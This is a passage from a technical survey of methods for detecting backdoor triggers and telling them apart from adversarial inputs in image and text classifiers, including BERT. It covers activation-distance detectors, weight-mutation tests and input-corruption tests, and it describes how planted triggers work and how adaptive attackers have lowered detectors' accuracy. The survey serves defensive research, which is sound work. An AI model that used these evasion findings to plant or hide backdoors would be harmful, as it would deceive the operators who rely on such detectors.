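Christiano and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs 1 for exactly one string of bits and 0 for all others. In one scenario, an attacker picks the string for which the function outputs 1, moves the 1 to a random other string, and gives the defender the new function with the original string. In the other, nobody tampers with the function, and the defender gets it with a random string. Either way, the defender sees a function whose single 1 is in a random place, along with an unrelated string that gets 0, so no test can do better than guessing whether an attacker changed the output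 for that string. Christiano and colleagues exclude this situation by making the attacker commit to the original function before a random draw selects the trigger.

The distinctions between the three kinds therefore call for different evidence:

| Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| Did someone plant this behaviour? | Records of training, or a clean version of the model |
| Did someone search for this input? | Records of where the input came from |
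| Does the input come from a new source? | Knowledge of the training data |
| Did the model use an unusual mechanism? | The model, the input and a trusted set |
| Does the same pattern change the output on other pictures? | The model, the pattern and some other pictures |
| Does a slight disturbance restore the old label? | The model and the input |

A detector in a deployed system usually has the evidence for the last three rows and has to infer the answers to the first three. This works when an attack leaves traces that ordinary training rarely leaves. A white square that overrides everything else in an image is good evidence of a planted trigger, because few datasets would produce that response unless someone had tampered with them. The same effect from a tennis ball is much weaker evidence, since ordinary training on ImageNet also produces it. The operator may want to correct the classifier's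 response to tennis balls whether or not someone planted it, but only the training records could show whether to stop trusting the supplier.

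## Detectors that measure distance from normal activations

Each layer of a classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, its activations. A layer that produces 512 numbers represents each image as a point in a 512-dimensional space. Training pulls images of the same class together, so in the later layers normal photographs of cats form one cloud of points and normal photographs of airplanes form another. A detector can record where these clouds lie and flag any input whose point falls outside them.

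Such a detector can cover several kinds of anomaly because it models only normal activations. In principle, its designer doesn't need an example of any anomaly. The noise on the cat and the square on the dog must each change the activations enough to change the model's prediction, and the kite combines shapes that no training photograph combined. Each of these can move the activations out of the clouds and raise the score, but the score doesn't show which kind of anomaly caused the rise. An anomaly can also land inside a cloud, where the detector may miss it.

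### The Mahalanobis detector

The best-known detector of this type uses the Mahalanobis distance, which gives a deviation more weight if normal inputs rarely deviate in that direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to image classifiers that were already trained. They tested it on both out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs, which most earlier work had treated separately. The detector works like this:

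1. Run the labelled training pictures through the network and record the activations at several layers.
2. At each layer, compute the mean activations of each class.
3. Subtract from each picture's activations the mean of its class, and compute one covariance matrix from all the differences. This matrix describes how much the activations vary and which of them vary together. All classes share it.
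4. For a new input, compute the distance to every class mean and find the nearest class.
5. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that brings the input closer to that class, and measure the distance again. This is an adversarial attack in reverse, and it helps to separate normal inputs from anomalies.
6. Add up the distances from all the layers, giving each layer its own weight.

Write h(x) for the activations of input x at one layer, μ_c for the mean of class c and Σ for the shared covariance matrix. The squared distance is

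d²(x) = min over classes c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

If the activations vary independently of one another, this is the sum of the squared deviations, each divided by its variance.

Suppose a layer has only two activations and the classifier has two classes. Activations for cat images have a mean of (0, 0), and those for airplane images have a mean of (4, 0). Within each class, the first activation has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.04. The model receives three anomalous inputs: a cat with adversarial noise, a cat with a white square that triggers a backdoor, and a fox, which is missing from the training set.

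| Input | Activations | Squared distance to cats | Squared distance to airplanes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with computed noise | (4, 0.8) | 16 + 16 = 32 | 0 + 16 = 16 | 16 |
| Cat with a white square | (4, −0.8) | 16 + 16 = 32 | 0 + 16 = 16 | 16 |
| Fox | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 12.25 + 0.25 = 12.5 | 0.5 |

If normal activations follow a bell curve, about 5% of normal inputs score above 6 and only about one in 3,000 scores above 16, so the detector flags both attacks. Ordinary distance would not have worked, because the attacked cats are only 0.8 from the airplane mean, closer than a normal airplane at (5, 0). The detector misses the fox because it is closer to the cat mean than 78% of normal inputs are to their own class mean.

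The two attacks moved the second activation in opposite directions, but both score 16 because squaring the deviation removes its sign. The sign could separate these two cases, but only for someone who already knew which direction each attack moves the activation.

### What the layer weights were fitted on

One test used a CIFAR-10 classifier, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar pictures. The Mahalanobis distance at the last layer alone gave an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for a simple detector that uses the classifier's highest class probability. Adding the other layers and the pixel change raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC to 0.991. On adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 pictures, the full detector's AUROC ranged from 0.916 to 0.999, depending on the attack.

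Lee and colleagues chose the layer weights by logistic regression on labelled anomalies, so these results depend on more than a model of normal inputs. For the out-of-distribution tests, they used 1,000 normal images and 1,000 from the same source as the anomalies in the test. For the adversarial tests, they set aside a tenth of the test images for fitting. An operator who doesn't know which kind of anomaly to expect can't choose the weights this way.

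They therefore also fitted the weights on adversarial pictures made with a single large gradient step and tested the detector on everything else. The table gives the AUROC for one type of network, a 34-layer ResNet. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are attacks designed to change a picture very little.

| Training data of the classifier | Anomalies | Weights fitted on the same kind of anomaly | Weights fitted on single-step attacks |
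|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.991 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.984 | 0.844 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 0.982 | 0.823 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 0.958 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 0.916 | 0.781 |

The detector still beat the alternatives in nearly all of these comparisons, but AUROC understates the loss. At a false positive rate of 5%, the CIFAR-100 detector caught only 41.9% of house numbers, down from 91.9%. One detector can cover both kinds of anomaly, but the best published figures come from detectors tuned to one kind.

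### Directions that the classifier barely uses

A shared covariance matrix is an implausible assumption, since nothing in ordinary training makes every class vary in the same way. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, set out to explain why the detector works anyway. They start from the fact that one can always rotate the axes so that normal activations are uncorrelated along them. The squared distance to a class mean then becomes

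d² = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … 

where yᵢ is the deviation along direction i and λᵢ is the variance of normal inputs in that direction. A small variance in the denominator makes even a small deviation count heavily.

They sorted the 512 directions in the last layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier by variance. Using only the top nine, they could classify pictures with 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512, compared with 20.5% using the other 503. But the other 503 were better for detecting house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.881 for the top nine and slightly less than 0.941 for the full distance. Adversarial pictures also deviated more than normal ones along directions of low variance. Similarly, in the two-class example, the second activation is useless for telling cats from airplanes but contributes all 16 points of the attacks' scores.

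The classes mattered little. When Kamoi and Kobayashi fitted a single Gaussian to all the training images and measured the distance from its mean, the AUROC on images of house numbers was again 0.939.

This finding limits what we can learn about the model's mechanism from an alarm. The deviation that raises the score may have little to do with why the classifier output "airplane". For example, a computed perturbation might change the label by moving the activations in one direction and set off the alarm by moving them in many others.

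The pattern doesn't hold for every network. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, removed directions step by step from a range of large pretrained image models. One model detected unfamiliar pictures best using mainly its low-variance directions. Some came close to their best result with a few high-variance directions, and others needed most of the directions.

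### Later variants and current benchmarks

One variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single bell curve fitted to all normal inputs. Ren and colleagues proposed it in 2021 to catch unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data. In the two-class example with equally many cats and airplanes, this curve has its centre at (2, 0) and variances of 5 and 0.04. The fox then scores 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, and each attacked cat scores 16 − 16.8 = −0.8. An airplane exactly at its class mean also scores −0.8, so the relative distance misses both attacks. The subtraction cancels the contribution of any direction in which activations vary as much within the classes as across the whole training set, and in this example the attacks show up only in such a direction. Real networks are less clear-cut than this example, but a variant that does well on unfamiliar pictures may still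 miss attacks.

Another variant corrects for the length of the activation vector. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the detector failed on some highly accurate classifiers. With one that had 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, the detector missed 58.2% of the pictures in NINCO, a collection of unfamiliar objects with all ImageNet content removed, at a false positive rate of 5%. The lengths of the vectors varied far more than bell curves with a shared covariance would allow, and inputs with short vectors got low distance scores whether or not they were familiar. This also explained why the detector often missed plain black pictures, which produce small activations.

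They address this by first dividing every activation vector by its length. On that classifier, the share of NINCO pictures missed fell to 31.3%. The average share missed across 44 ImageNet classifiers and five collections of unfamiliar pictures fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. A few classifiers gained nothing, mostly ones whose vector lengths already varied about as much as bell curves predict. Janiak and colleagues instead divide by a power of the length, which they choose using only normal data. They found that the best power differs from model to model and that a classifier's accuracy poorly predicts how well the detector will work on it.

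*Representation Trajectories Matter* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent broad comparison. It covers 38 image models on four benchmarks and separates "near" anomalies, which resemble the training classes, from "far" ones. Besides the relative and length-corrected distances, it includes X-Mahalanobis, which pools several layers, and a detector that uses the distance to the nearest training images. The table gives the share of anomalies each detector misses when it accepts 95% of normal inputs.

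| Detector | Near anomalies missed | Far anomalies missed | Near, with path evidence | Far, with path evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 42.9% | 24.8% | 40.8% | 19.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 43.6% | 24.1% | 38.0% | 13.7% |
| X-Mahalanobis | 46.2% | 22.4% | 45.5% | 18.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 51.9% | 29.2% | 46.6% | 18.5% |

The last two columns add evidence from the path an input takes through the layers. De la Jara and colleagues train a small network on normal inputs to predict an input's deviation at one layer from its deviation at the layer before. Large prediction errors raise the score. This helps less with near anomalies, probably because the classifier confidently assigns them to a familiar class and then processes them much like members of that class. Even the best combination in the table misses 38% of near anomalies.

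### Neighbours and layers

A bell curve only roughly describes how activations are distributed, and other detectors make no assumption about the distribution's shape. Jin and colleagues applied three such detectors, developed for adversarial inputs, to inputs containing backdoor triggers.

Kernel density measures how densely trusted inputs surround a new input. The detector averages exp(−r²/σ²) over the trusted inputs with the same predicted label, where r is the distance from the new input to each trusted input and σ sets how quickly a trusted input's contribution falls with distance. If the new input is far from all of them, the average is close to zero and the detector treats the input as abnormal.

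Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how fast the number of neighbours grows as one moves away from the input. With distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest trusted inputs, the estimate is

LID = −1 / [ average over i of log(rᵢ / r_k) ]

An input's estimated local intrinsic dimensionality is 1.4 if its three nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 4, and 19 if they are at 3.6, 3.8 and 4. An input outside the cloud of normal activations tends to be about equally far from all its neighbours, so a high estimate counts as abnormal.

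The layer-switching score measures how unusual the changes in an input's predicted label are from layer to layer. At each layer, a simple classifier predicts the label from the labels of the five trusted inputs with the most similar activations. The detector records how often this prediction changes between consecutive layers on trusted inputs. If it changes between two particular layers for only 2% of them, a new input whose prediction changes there has log 0.02, or −3.9, added to its score, while one whose prediction stays the same has log 0.98, or −0.02, added. The detector treats a strongly negative total as abnormal.

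Jin and colleagues tested these detectors on four backdoored models. Two, which recognised handwritten digits and traffic signs, had a white square as the trigger. The other two recognised faces, one with a square as the trigger and the other with a watermark spread across the picture. The adversarial inputs came from the Carlini-Wagner attack. Each cell gives the AUROC for telling adversarial inputs from normal ones, then for telling triggered inputs from normal ones.

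| Model | Kernel density | Local intrinsic dimensionality | Layer switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, square | 0.85 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, square | 0.80 / 0.99 | 0.91 / 0.99 | 0.85 / 0.96 |
| Faces, square | 0.81 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 0.88 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Faces, watermark | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.76 | 0.95 / 0.96 |

The detectors worked well on triggered inputs, and on most models they caught them more reliably than the adversarial inputs they were built for. Jin and colleagues attribute this to one trigger having to work on every picture, which pushes triggered inputs further from normal ones than an attack that makes the smallest change it can to a single picture. The watermark is an exception for two of the three detectors.

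The layer-switching results show why a method that detects abnormal inputs well can be poor at identifying their type. In the early layers, the cat with adversarial noise still has mostly cats as neighbours, and the dog with the trigger square has mostly dogs. In the later layers, both have mostly airplanes. Jin and colleagues concluded that adversarial and triggered inputs behave alike in activation space and that layer switching can hardly tell them apart. They also used the same kernel density threshold for both. A fourth test, which randomly alters the model's weights, did separate the two.

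### A detector for text

Text classifiers show the same effect. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, planted six kinds of backdoor in BERT, a language model often fine-tuned to classify text. One trigger was the meaningless word "mn", which made the model rate any film review as positive. At some layer of each model, the Mahalanobis distance separated triggered reviews from clean ones almost perfectly, but the layer varied with the attack. For one attack, the AUROC was 1.00 in the first six of the 12 layers and 0.86 in the last. For another, it peaked at 0.99 in layer 6 and fell to 0.52 in the last, little better than guessing.

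An operator who doesn't know the attack can't choose the right layer in advance. Chen and colleagues' detector, DAN, therefore measures the distance at every layer and keeps the most extreme result. Distances at different layers aren't directly comparable, so DAN first subtracts each layer's average distance on clean text and divides by the standard deviation. Chen and colleagues calculated these averages and standard deviations on one fifth of the clean examples, which they had held back when estimating the class means and covariance. Unlike Lee and colleagues' detector, DAN doesn't need labelled anomalies to combine its layers.

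With its threshold set to reject 5% of clean validation texts, DAN missed an average of 0.5% of triggered inputs on one collection of film reviews, 3.1% on another and 9.5% on a collection of tweets. In a comparison on four of the attacks, a detector that used only the last layer missed 70%, against 0.8% for DAN. In its weakest results, DAN missed 30% of triggered tweets under one attack and, on a newer language model, DeBERTa, 45% of reviews in which the trigger was a whole sentence.

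### Atypical activations and unfamiliar inputs

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to the whole approach in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A distance detector measures whether an input's activations are atypical for the model, not whether the input comes from a different source than the training data, and they argue that refining the distance cannot fix this.

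Their simplest demonstration is a classifier trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks and then shown dogs. Its training did not require it to distinguish dogs from cats, so the activations for the two overlap, and the Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 0.537. A person would immediately recognise the dogs as new, but the detector uses only the features that the classifier extracts from the pictures. The fox in the two-class example is the same kind of failure.

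To estimate how much of the problem comes from the activations themselves, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, an advantage no real detector has. Even so, it couldn't fully separate the two on hard datasets, and its error stayed above 5% with a very large model trained on data from across the internet. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier can miss a curved boundary. Still, all the real detectors they compared did worse on those datasets.

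A second part of the error comes from activations that don't help separate normal inputs from unfamiliar ones. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best separated one out-of-distribution image dataset, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing these directions requires knowing the anomalies in advance, and directions chosen for one dataset made the detector worse on others.

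A more accurate model of normal inputs can make a detector worse, as Li and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example. Normal inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and anomalies a bell curve around 2, both with a variance of 1. A detector with a perfect model of the normal inputs scores each input by its distance from 0, so a normal input at −2 gets the same score as an anomaly at 2. This detector has an AUROC of 0.86. A detector that wrongly places the centre of the normal inputs far to the left ranks inputs by how far right they lie, and has an AUROC of 0.92. The best score depends on how likely an input is under both distributions, but a detector of this kind models only the normal one. Li and colleagues saw the same effect on real activations, where gradually replacing the estimated covariance matrix with a trivial one made the model of normal inputs worse and the detector better.

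The objection is strongest when the goal is to detect new kinds of object. It is weaker when the goal is to detect unusual mechanisms, because a classifier that labels a dog "cat" for its fur and ears is using its usual mechanism. Atypical activations indicate an unusual mechanism more reliably than they indicate an unfamiliar source, but still imperfectly. A ship in fog may produce atypical activations even though the classifier recognises it in the usual way. Many of the directions that raise the score also hardly affect the label.

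Another weakness is that attackers can make activations look normal on purpose. Kamoi and Kobayashi cite a report by Carlini and Wagner that several earlier detectors of adversarial inputs were relatively easy to bypass. DAN held up fairly well when Chen and colleagues tested it against three backdoors designed to evade this kind of detector, missing 0%, 1.5% and 10.2% of triggered reviews. The tests only covered attacks that existed at the time, so a determined attacker might evade DAN more often.

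*mad research update*, a report from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, mainly covers tests of such detectors on language models but includes an exploratory experiment on adversarial images. The Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of around 0.8 on an ordinary image classifier, depending on the layer. In a shorter summary, EleutherAI calls adversarial images "relatively easy" to detect with off-the-shelf techniques, but adds that it didn't test whether the detectors themselves withstand attack. The result therefore applies to attackers who target only the classifier and don't know that a detector is in use.

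The same detector did no better than chance on a classifier built to resist adversarial inputs. EleutherAI doesn't explain why. One possibility is that small changes can fool a robust classifier only by strengthening features that it also uses on normal pictures, which would leave the activations looking typical. The experiment included only one robust model, but if the result holds for others, developers who adopt the standard defense against adversarial inputs can't rely on a distance detector to catch the attacks that still succeed.

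## Disturbing the input or the weights to tell adversarial inputs from triggered ones

Some tests disturb the input or the model's weights and check whether the predicted label changes. Unlike a distance score, this can sometimes show whether an input is adversarial or triggered. A slight disturbance tends to change the label of an adversarial input, while the label of a triggered input tends to survive even a strong one. The usual explanation is that adversarial inputs lie closer than triggered ones to the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the classifier switches from one label to another.

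### Distance from the boundary

A search for the smallest change that alters one picture's label stops just past the model's decision boundary, while a trigger also has to work on pictures that start far from that boundary.

Suppose three pictures lie 1, 2 and 5 units from the boundary. Attacking each one separately could move them by 1.1, 2.1 and 5.1 units, leaving each 0.1 past the boundary. A trigger that moves every picture by the same amount has to move them by 5.1 units to get them all across, which leaves them 4.1, 3.1 and 0.1 past it. Most triggered inputs therefore end up deep inside the target class, but the picture that started farthest from the boundary ends up as close to it as an adversarial one. Training on poisoned pictures probably increases the difference between triggered and adversarial inputs, because it raises the model's confidence in the target class whenever the trigger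 is present.

Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, tested the adversarial half of this argument. They took a handwritten 0 and computed nine adversarial versions, one misclassified as each of the other digits. They then drew 10,000 random points from a small cube around each version in input space. The classifier labelled most of these points 0, which suggests that each adversarial version was in a small region of the wrong label surrounded by the right one.

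Slightly changing the weights moves the boundary, so it should have a similar effect to moving the input. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, made 500 altered copies of a classifier by reversing the signs of a few randomly chosen neurons' weights. They kept only copies with at least 90% of the original accuracy. For each input they measured the flip rate, the share of copies that gave it a different label. With 1% of neurons altered, normal handwritten digits had an average flip rate of 1.3%, compared with 12% to 51% for adversarial ones, depending on the attack. On CIFAR-10, with 0.3% of neurons altered, the rates were 2.2% for normal pictures and 10% to 31% for adversarial ones.

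The differences between attacks fit the boundary argument less well. The argument predicts a higher flip rate for adversarial inputs from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change, than for those from a single large gradient step, which doesn't try to keep the change minimal. This held on CIFAR-10, where the rates were 20% for Carlini-Wagner and 14% for the gradient step. But on handwritten digits, Carlini-Wagner produced the most stable adversarial inputs, with a flip rate of 12%, compared with 48% for the gradient step. The distance past the boundary is therefore only part of what makes a label fragile.

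### The two-stage mutation test

Jin and colleagues extended this test to triggered inputs. They add random Gaussian noise to the weights of the network's fully connected layers, the layers in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. The test has two stages:

1. Run the input through up to 100 copies of the model with a little noise in their weights. If the label flips often, report an adversarial input and stop.
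2. Otherwise, run it through up to 100 copies with much more noise, enough to change the labels of most normal inputs. If the label rarely flips, report a triggered input. If it flips often, report a normal one.

Normal and triggered inputs both keep their predicted labels under a little noise, so the second stage needs a disturbance that destroys the model's normal behaviour but leaves the backdoor working. A changed label then points to a normal input, whereas in the first stage it pointed to an adversarial one.

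The test doesn't always need all 100 copies, because it can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Let h be the flip rate that separates the two verdicts and δ a margin around it. After n copies and z flips, the test computes

R = [p₁^z (1 − p₁)^(n − z)] / [p₀^z (1 − p₀)^(n − z)], with p₁ = h − δ and p₀ = h + δ

R is the probability of this result if the true flip rate is slightly below h, divided by its probability if the rate is slightly above h. Every flip lowers R, and every copy that keeps the label raises it. The test puts the rate above h once R falls to β/(1 − α), and below h once R rises to (1 − β)/α. Here α and β are the error rates the operator accepts. If both are 5%, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the limits are about 0.053 and 19.

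The flip counts below are invented. In the small-noise stage, let h be 10% and δ be 5%, so each flip divides R by 3 and each unchanged label multiplies it by about 1.12. In the large-noise stage, let h be 50% and δ be 10%, so each flip divides R by 1.5 and each unchanged label multiplies it by 1.5.

| Input | Small noise | Large noise | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with computed noise | 3 flips in 6 copies, R = 0.052 | Not needed | Adversarial |
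| Dog with a white square | 0 flips in 27 copies, R = 20 | 0 flips in 8 copies, R = 26 | Triggered |
| Clean cat | 0 flips in 27 copies, R = 20 | 9 flips in 10 copies, R = 0.039 | Normal |

Jin and colleagues ran the test on the same four backdoored models they had used for their activation-based detectors, again with Carlini-Wagner as the adversarial attack. The AUROC columns show how well the test separates each kind of attack from normal inputs.

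| Model | AUROC, adversarial | AUROC, triggered | Time for the test | Time for an ordinary prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, square | 0.98 | 0.93 | 230 ms | 1.5 ms |
| Traffic signs, square | 0.94 | 0.82 | 246 ms | 1.6 ms |
| Faces, square | 0.92 | 0.97 | 431 ms | 7.1 ms |
| Faces, watermark | 0.85 | 0.81 | 437 ms | 7.8 ms |

The activation-based detectors were faster, and for each model at least one of them was better at catching triggered inputs. The mutation test's advantage is that it gives different results for the two attacks. When Jin and colleagues plotted the flip counts of 500 inputs of each kind, many of the model copies with small noise changed the labels of adversarial inputs, while triggered inputs were as stable as normal ones. Under large noise, most normal inputs changed label but most triggered inputs didn't.

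At the thresholds Jin and colleagues considered, the test caught only about 80% to 90% of triggered inputs. They explain that some triggered inputs also lie near the boundary and flip under large noise, like the third picture in the example above.

Too much noise in the first stage changes the model's predictions on normal inputs, and too little in the second leaves those predictions unchanged, so the inputs look triggered. Jin and colleagues found good noise levels by experiment, and the first-stage level differed from model to model. An operator without examples of the attacks can check how normal inputs respond to noise, but not how much noise a backdoor will withstand.

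### Why tests for adversarial inputs miss triggers

Earlier detectors of adversarial inputs disturb the picture rather than the weights. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) compares the model's output on a picture with its output on a simplified version, which has fewer shades per pixel or smoother transitions between neighbouring pixels, and flags the picture if the outputs differ greatly. For example, reducing a picture to only black and white pixels removes an adversarial change from every pixel that the change didn't push past mid-grey. The method detected 98% of adversarial digits and 85% of adversarial pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, at a false positive rate of around 5%. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the detector.

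Cao and Gong use random noise to correct the label instead of flagging the input. Like randomised smoothing, their region-based classifier takes a majority vote among random points near the input, but draws them from a cube. They choose the largest cube that doesn't reduce accuracy on clean validation images. Targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks always succeeded against the ordinary classifier, but against the region-based one they succeeded less than 20% of the time on digits and less than 7% on CIFAR-10.

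Neither method works well against backdoors. Both disturb the picture only slightly, to preserve the labels of normal inputs, and a trigger such as a white square also survives smoothing, rounding or a little random noise. When Jin and colleagues squeezed triggered inputs, the model's confidence barely changed, which feature squeezing treats as a sign of a normal input. In region-based voting, most of the neighbours of a triggered picture still contain a working trigger, so the model assigns them to the target class.

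### Blending, brightening and corrupting the picture

To detect a trigger, a test has to disturb the picture so much that a normal one would lose its label. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, blend the incoming picture with 100 clean pictures, one at a time. A cat blended with a truck, a ship and a frog should leave the model unsure, but if a white square is visible in every blend, the model keeps answering "airplane" with confidence. STRIP measures the model's uncertainty by the average entropy

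H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

where N is the number of blends and yₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives class i on blend n. A blend that the model splits evenly between two classes contributes 1 bit, while one that it assigns to a single class with 99.9% probability contributes about 0.01. Low entropy counts as a sign of a trigger. The defender sets the threshold using clean pictures alone.

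In one of Gao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the lowest entropy among 2,000 clean pictures was 0.029, and the highest among 2,000 triggered ones was below 10⁻⁸. A weakness of the formula is that it measures how unsure the model is about each blend, not how much the labels differ between blends, so a clean picture whose blends receive confident but different labels would also get a low score.

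STRIP assumes that the trigger works whatever else is in the picture and that it remains recognisable after blending. Gao and colleagues broke the first assumption with a trigger that made the model label pictures from seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as "horse" but seldom worked on ships and trucks. They concluded that STRIP would probably miss such a trigger unless the defender already had triggered examples. *MISA* (2021) reports cases where the second assumption fails. Some blends of a triggered picture no longer activated the backdoor, and for some models the entropies of clean and triggered pictures overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. The blends are also out-of-distribution, so the model's uncertainty about them is hard to predict.

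Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, brighten the picture instead. They multiply every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capping the results at the maximum pixel value, and score the input by the fraction of these five versions that keep the original label. Normal pictures tend to lose their labels as they wash out, while triggered ones tend to keep them. The test needs only the model's labels, not its probabilities.

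SCALE-UP assumes that a trigger still works when it is made brighter. Guo and colleagues support this with a theorem, but its conditions are far from those of a typical attack. The theorem treats the network as a simple kernel method, which classifies an input by its similarity to the training examples, and it holds in the limit where poisoned examples are as numerous as clean ones. The experiments are better evidence. On CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP's AUROC was 0.97 for a patch trigger, 0.92 for a trigger that warps the whole image and 0.95 for one that varies between images. STRIP did no better than chance on the last two. SCALE-UP was weakest, at 0.82, on an attack whose trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, which lies between an ordinary adversarial perturbation and a backdoor trigger.

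Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, looked for cases where brightening misleads the detector. Some triggers vanish when their pixels reach the maximum value, and others merge with the background. For example, a white square on a pale dog disappears once brightening turns the dog white too. Some clean pictures keep their labels because the main object is dark and retains its shape when brightened. When a trigger was blended faintly over the whole picture, clean and poisoned pictures had indistinguishable scores. Pal and colleagues therefore search for the part of the picture that matters to the backdoor and brighten only that part. They designed this version to find poisoned pictures in a training set, where it can compare many examples, so it doesn't directly replace a test on single inputs.

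Experiments with the detection method TeCo qualify the claim that triggers are robust. In *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) applied 15 common corruptions, such as noise, to images at five levels of severity. Clean images lost their labels at similar levels under every corruption, while triggered images withstood some corruptions well and lost their labels quickly under others. TeCo records the lowest level at which each corruption changes an image's label, or 6 if the label never changes, and computes the standard deviation of these levels.

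In an invented example with five corruptions, the predicted label for a clean picture might change at levels 3, 4, 3, 4 and 3, a standard deviation of 0.49. A triggered picture might give 6, 6, 1, 6 and 2, a standard deviation of 2.2. TeCo would flag only the triggered picture at a threshold of 1, which Liu and colleagues suggest for defenders with no data to set their own. The method assumes nothing about the trigger's shape or size and needs no clean pictures. But it relies on the trigger withstanding some corruptions better than others, so it would miss one that withstood every corruption or failed under all of them at the same level.

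### Newer tests

*IBD-PSC* (2024) applies the idea of SCALE-UP to the weights. It multiplies the weights of the later batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's activations, and checks whether the model remains confident in the original label. The model tends to stay more confident on triggered inputs than on clean ones. Since weights have no maximum value, this also avoids the cut-off that occurs when pixel values are multiplied.

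Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *BaDExpert*, provide perhaps the clearest evidence that a backdoor can outlast a model's normal behaviour. They gently fine-tuned a backdoored model on a few clean pictures with deliberately wrong labels. Across many attacks, datasets and network types, the model lost most of its ability to classify clean pictures, but its backdoor still worked. The damaged copy can therefore be used to detect triggered inputs. If it gives an input the same label as the original model does, the backdoor probably produced that label.

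BaDExpert also fine-tunes a second copy on correct labels, which weakens the backdoor and preserves normal behaviour. It flags an input when the second copy's confidence in the label is low relative to the damaged copy's. It reached an AUROC of 0.997 against the warping trigger on CIFAR-10.

Some weight changes still affect triggered inputs strongly while having little effect on normal inputs, and Keenan and colleagues exploit these changes. The robustness of triggered inputs therefore depends on the direction of the weight change as well as its size.

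The most recent of these methods, TRIM (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026, *Beyond Small Patches*), divides the picture into regions, fills in one region at a time with plausible content and checks whether the label changes. If removing the white square turns "airplane" back into "dog", TRIM flags the square and removes it before the final prediction. In the best reported result, this cut the attack success rate to 1.16%.

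Removing the wings from a real airplane could also change the label, so TRIM skips large regions that probably show the main object or the background. It can also miss a weak trigger when the same picture contains a stronger one, because removing the weak one leaves the label unchanged. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy designed TRIM for backdoors, not to tell them from adversarial inputs. An adversarial input close to the decision boundary might change label when TRIM replaces almost any region, whereas a patch trigger should fail only when TRIM replaces the patch. That difference could help separate the two, but this would need testing.

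### Where the rule fails

An attacker can push an adversarial input well past the decision boundary. The Carlini-Wagner attack, for example, has a setting that makes it continue until the model is confident in the wrong label. When Cao and Gong doubled the noise in adversarial digits, the attack's success rate against region-based voting rose to as much as 64%. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes adversarial inputs that change the picture only slightly but are still misclassified after its colour depth is reduced. In the two-stage mutation test, an input far enough past the boundary could keep its wrong label under both the small and the large noise. The test would then report a backdoor in a clean model, though Jin and colleagues didn't test this case.

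Backdoor attackers can make the opposite adjustment. Guo and colleagues trained a model to label triggered pictures correctly when they were brightened. SCALE-UP's AUROC fell to 0.467, slightly worse than guessing, but a little random noise now often stopped the trigger from working. Guo and colleagues count this as an advantage for the defender, who could use noise to block the attack. It helps less with diagnosis, because a triggered input whose label changes easily looks like an adversarial one.

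Liu and colleagues tried a similar attack on TeCo and report that evading it makes the attack less effective. With a patch trigger, the setting that hid the trigger best lowered TeCo's AUROC from 0.91 to 0.58, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on clean pictures from 92% to 51%, which users would notice. With a faint trigger that differed from picture to picture, one version of the attack lowered the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.59 while clean accuracy fell only from 93% to 90%, and the attack still succeeded 92% of the time. The same attack failed to hide the trigger on traffic signs and CIFAR-100, where the AUROC stayed at 0.91, so it isn't a reliable way to evade TeCo.

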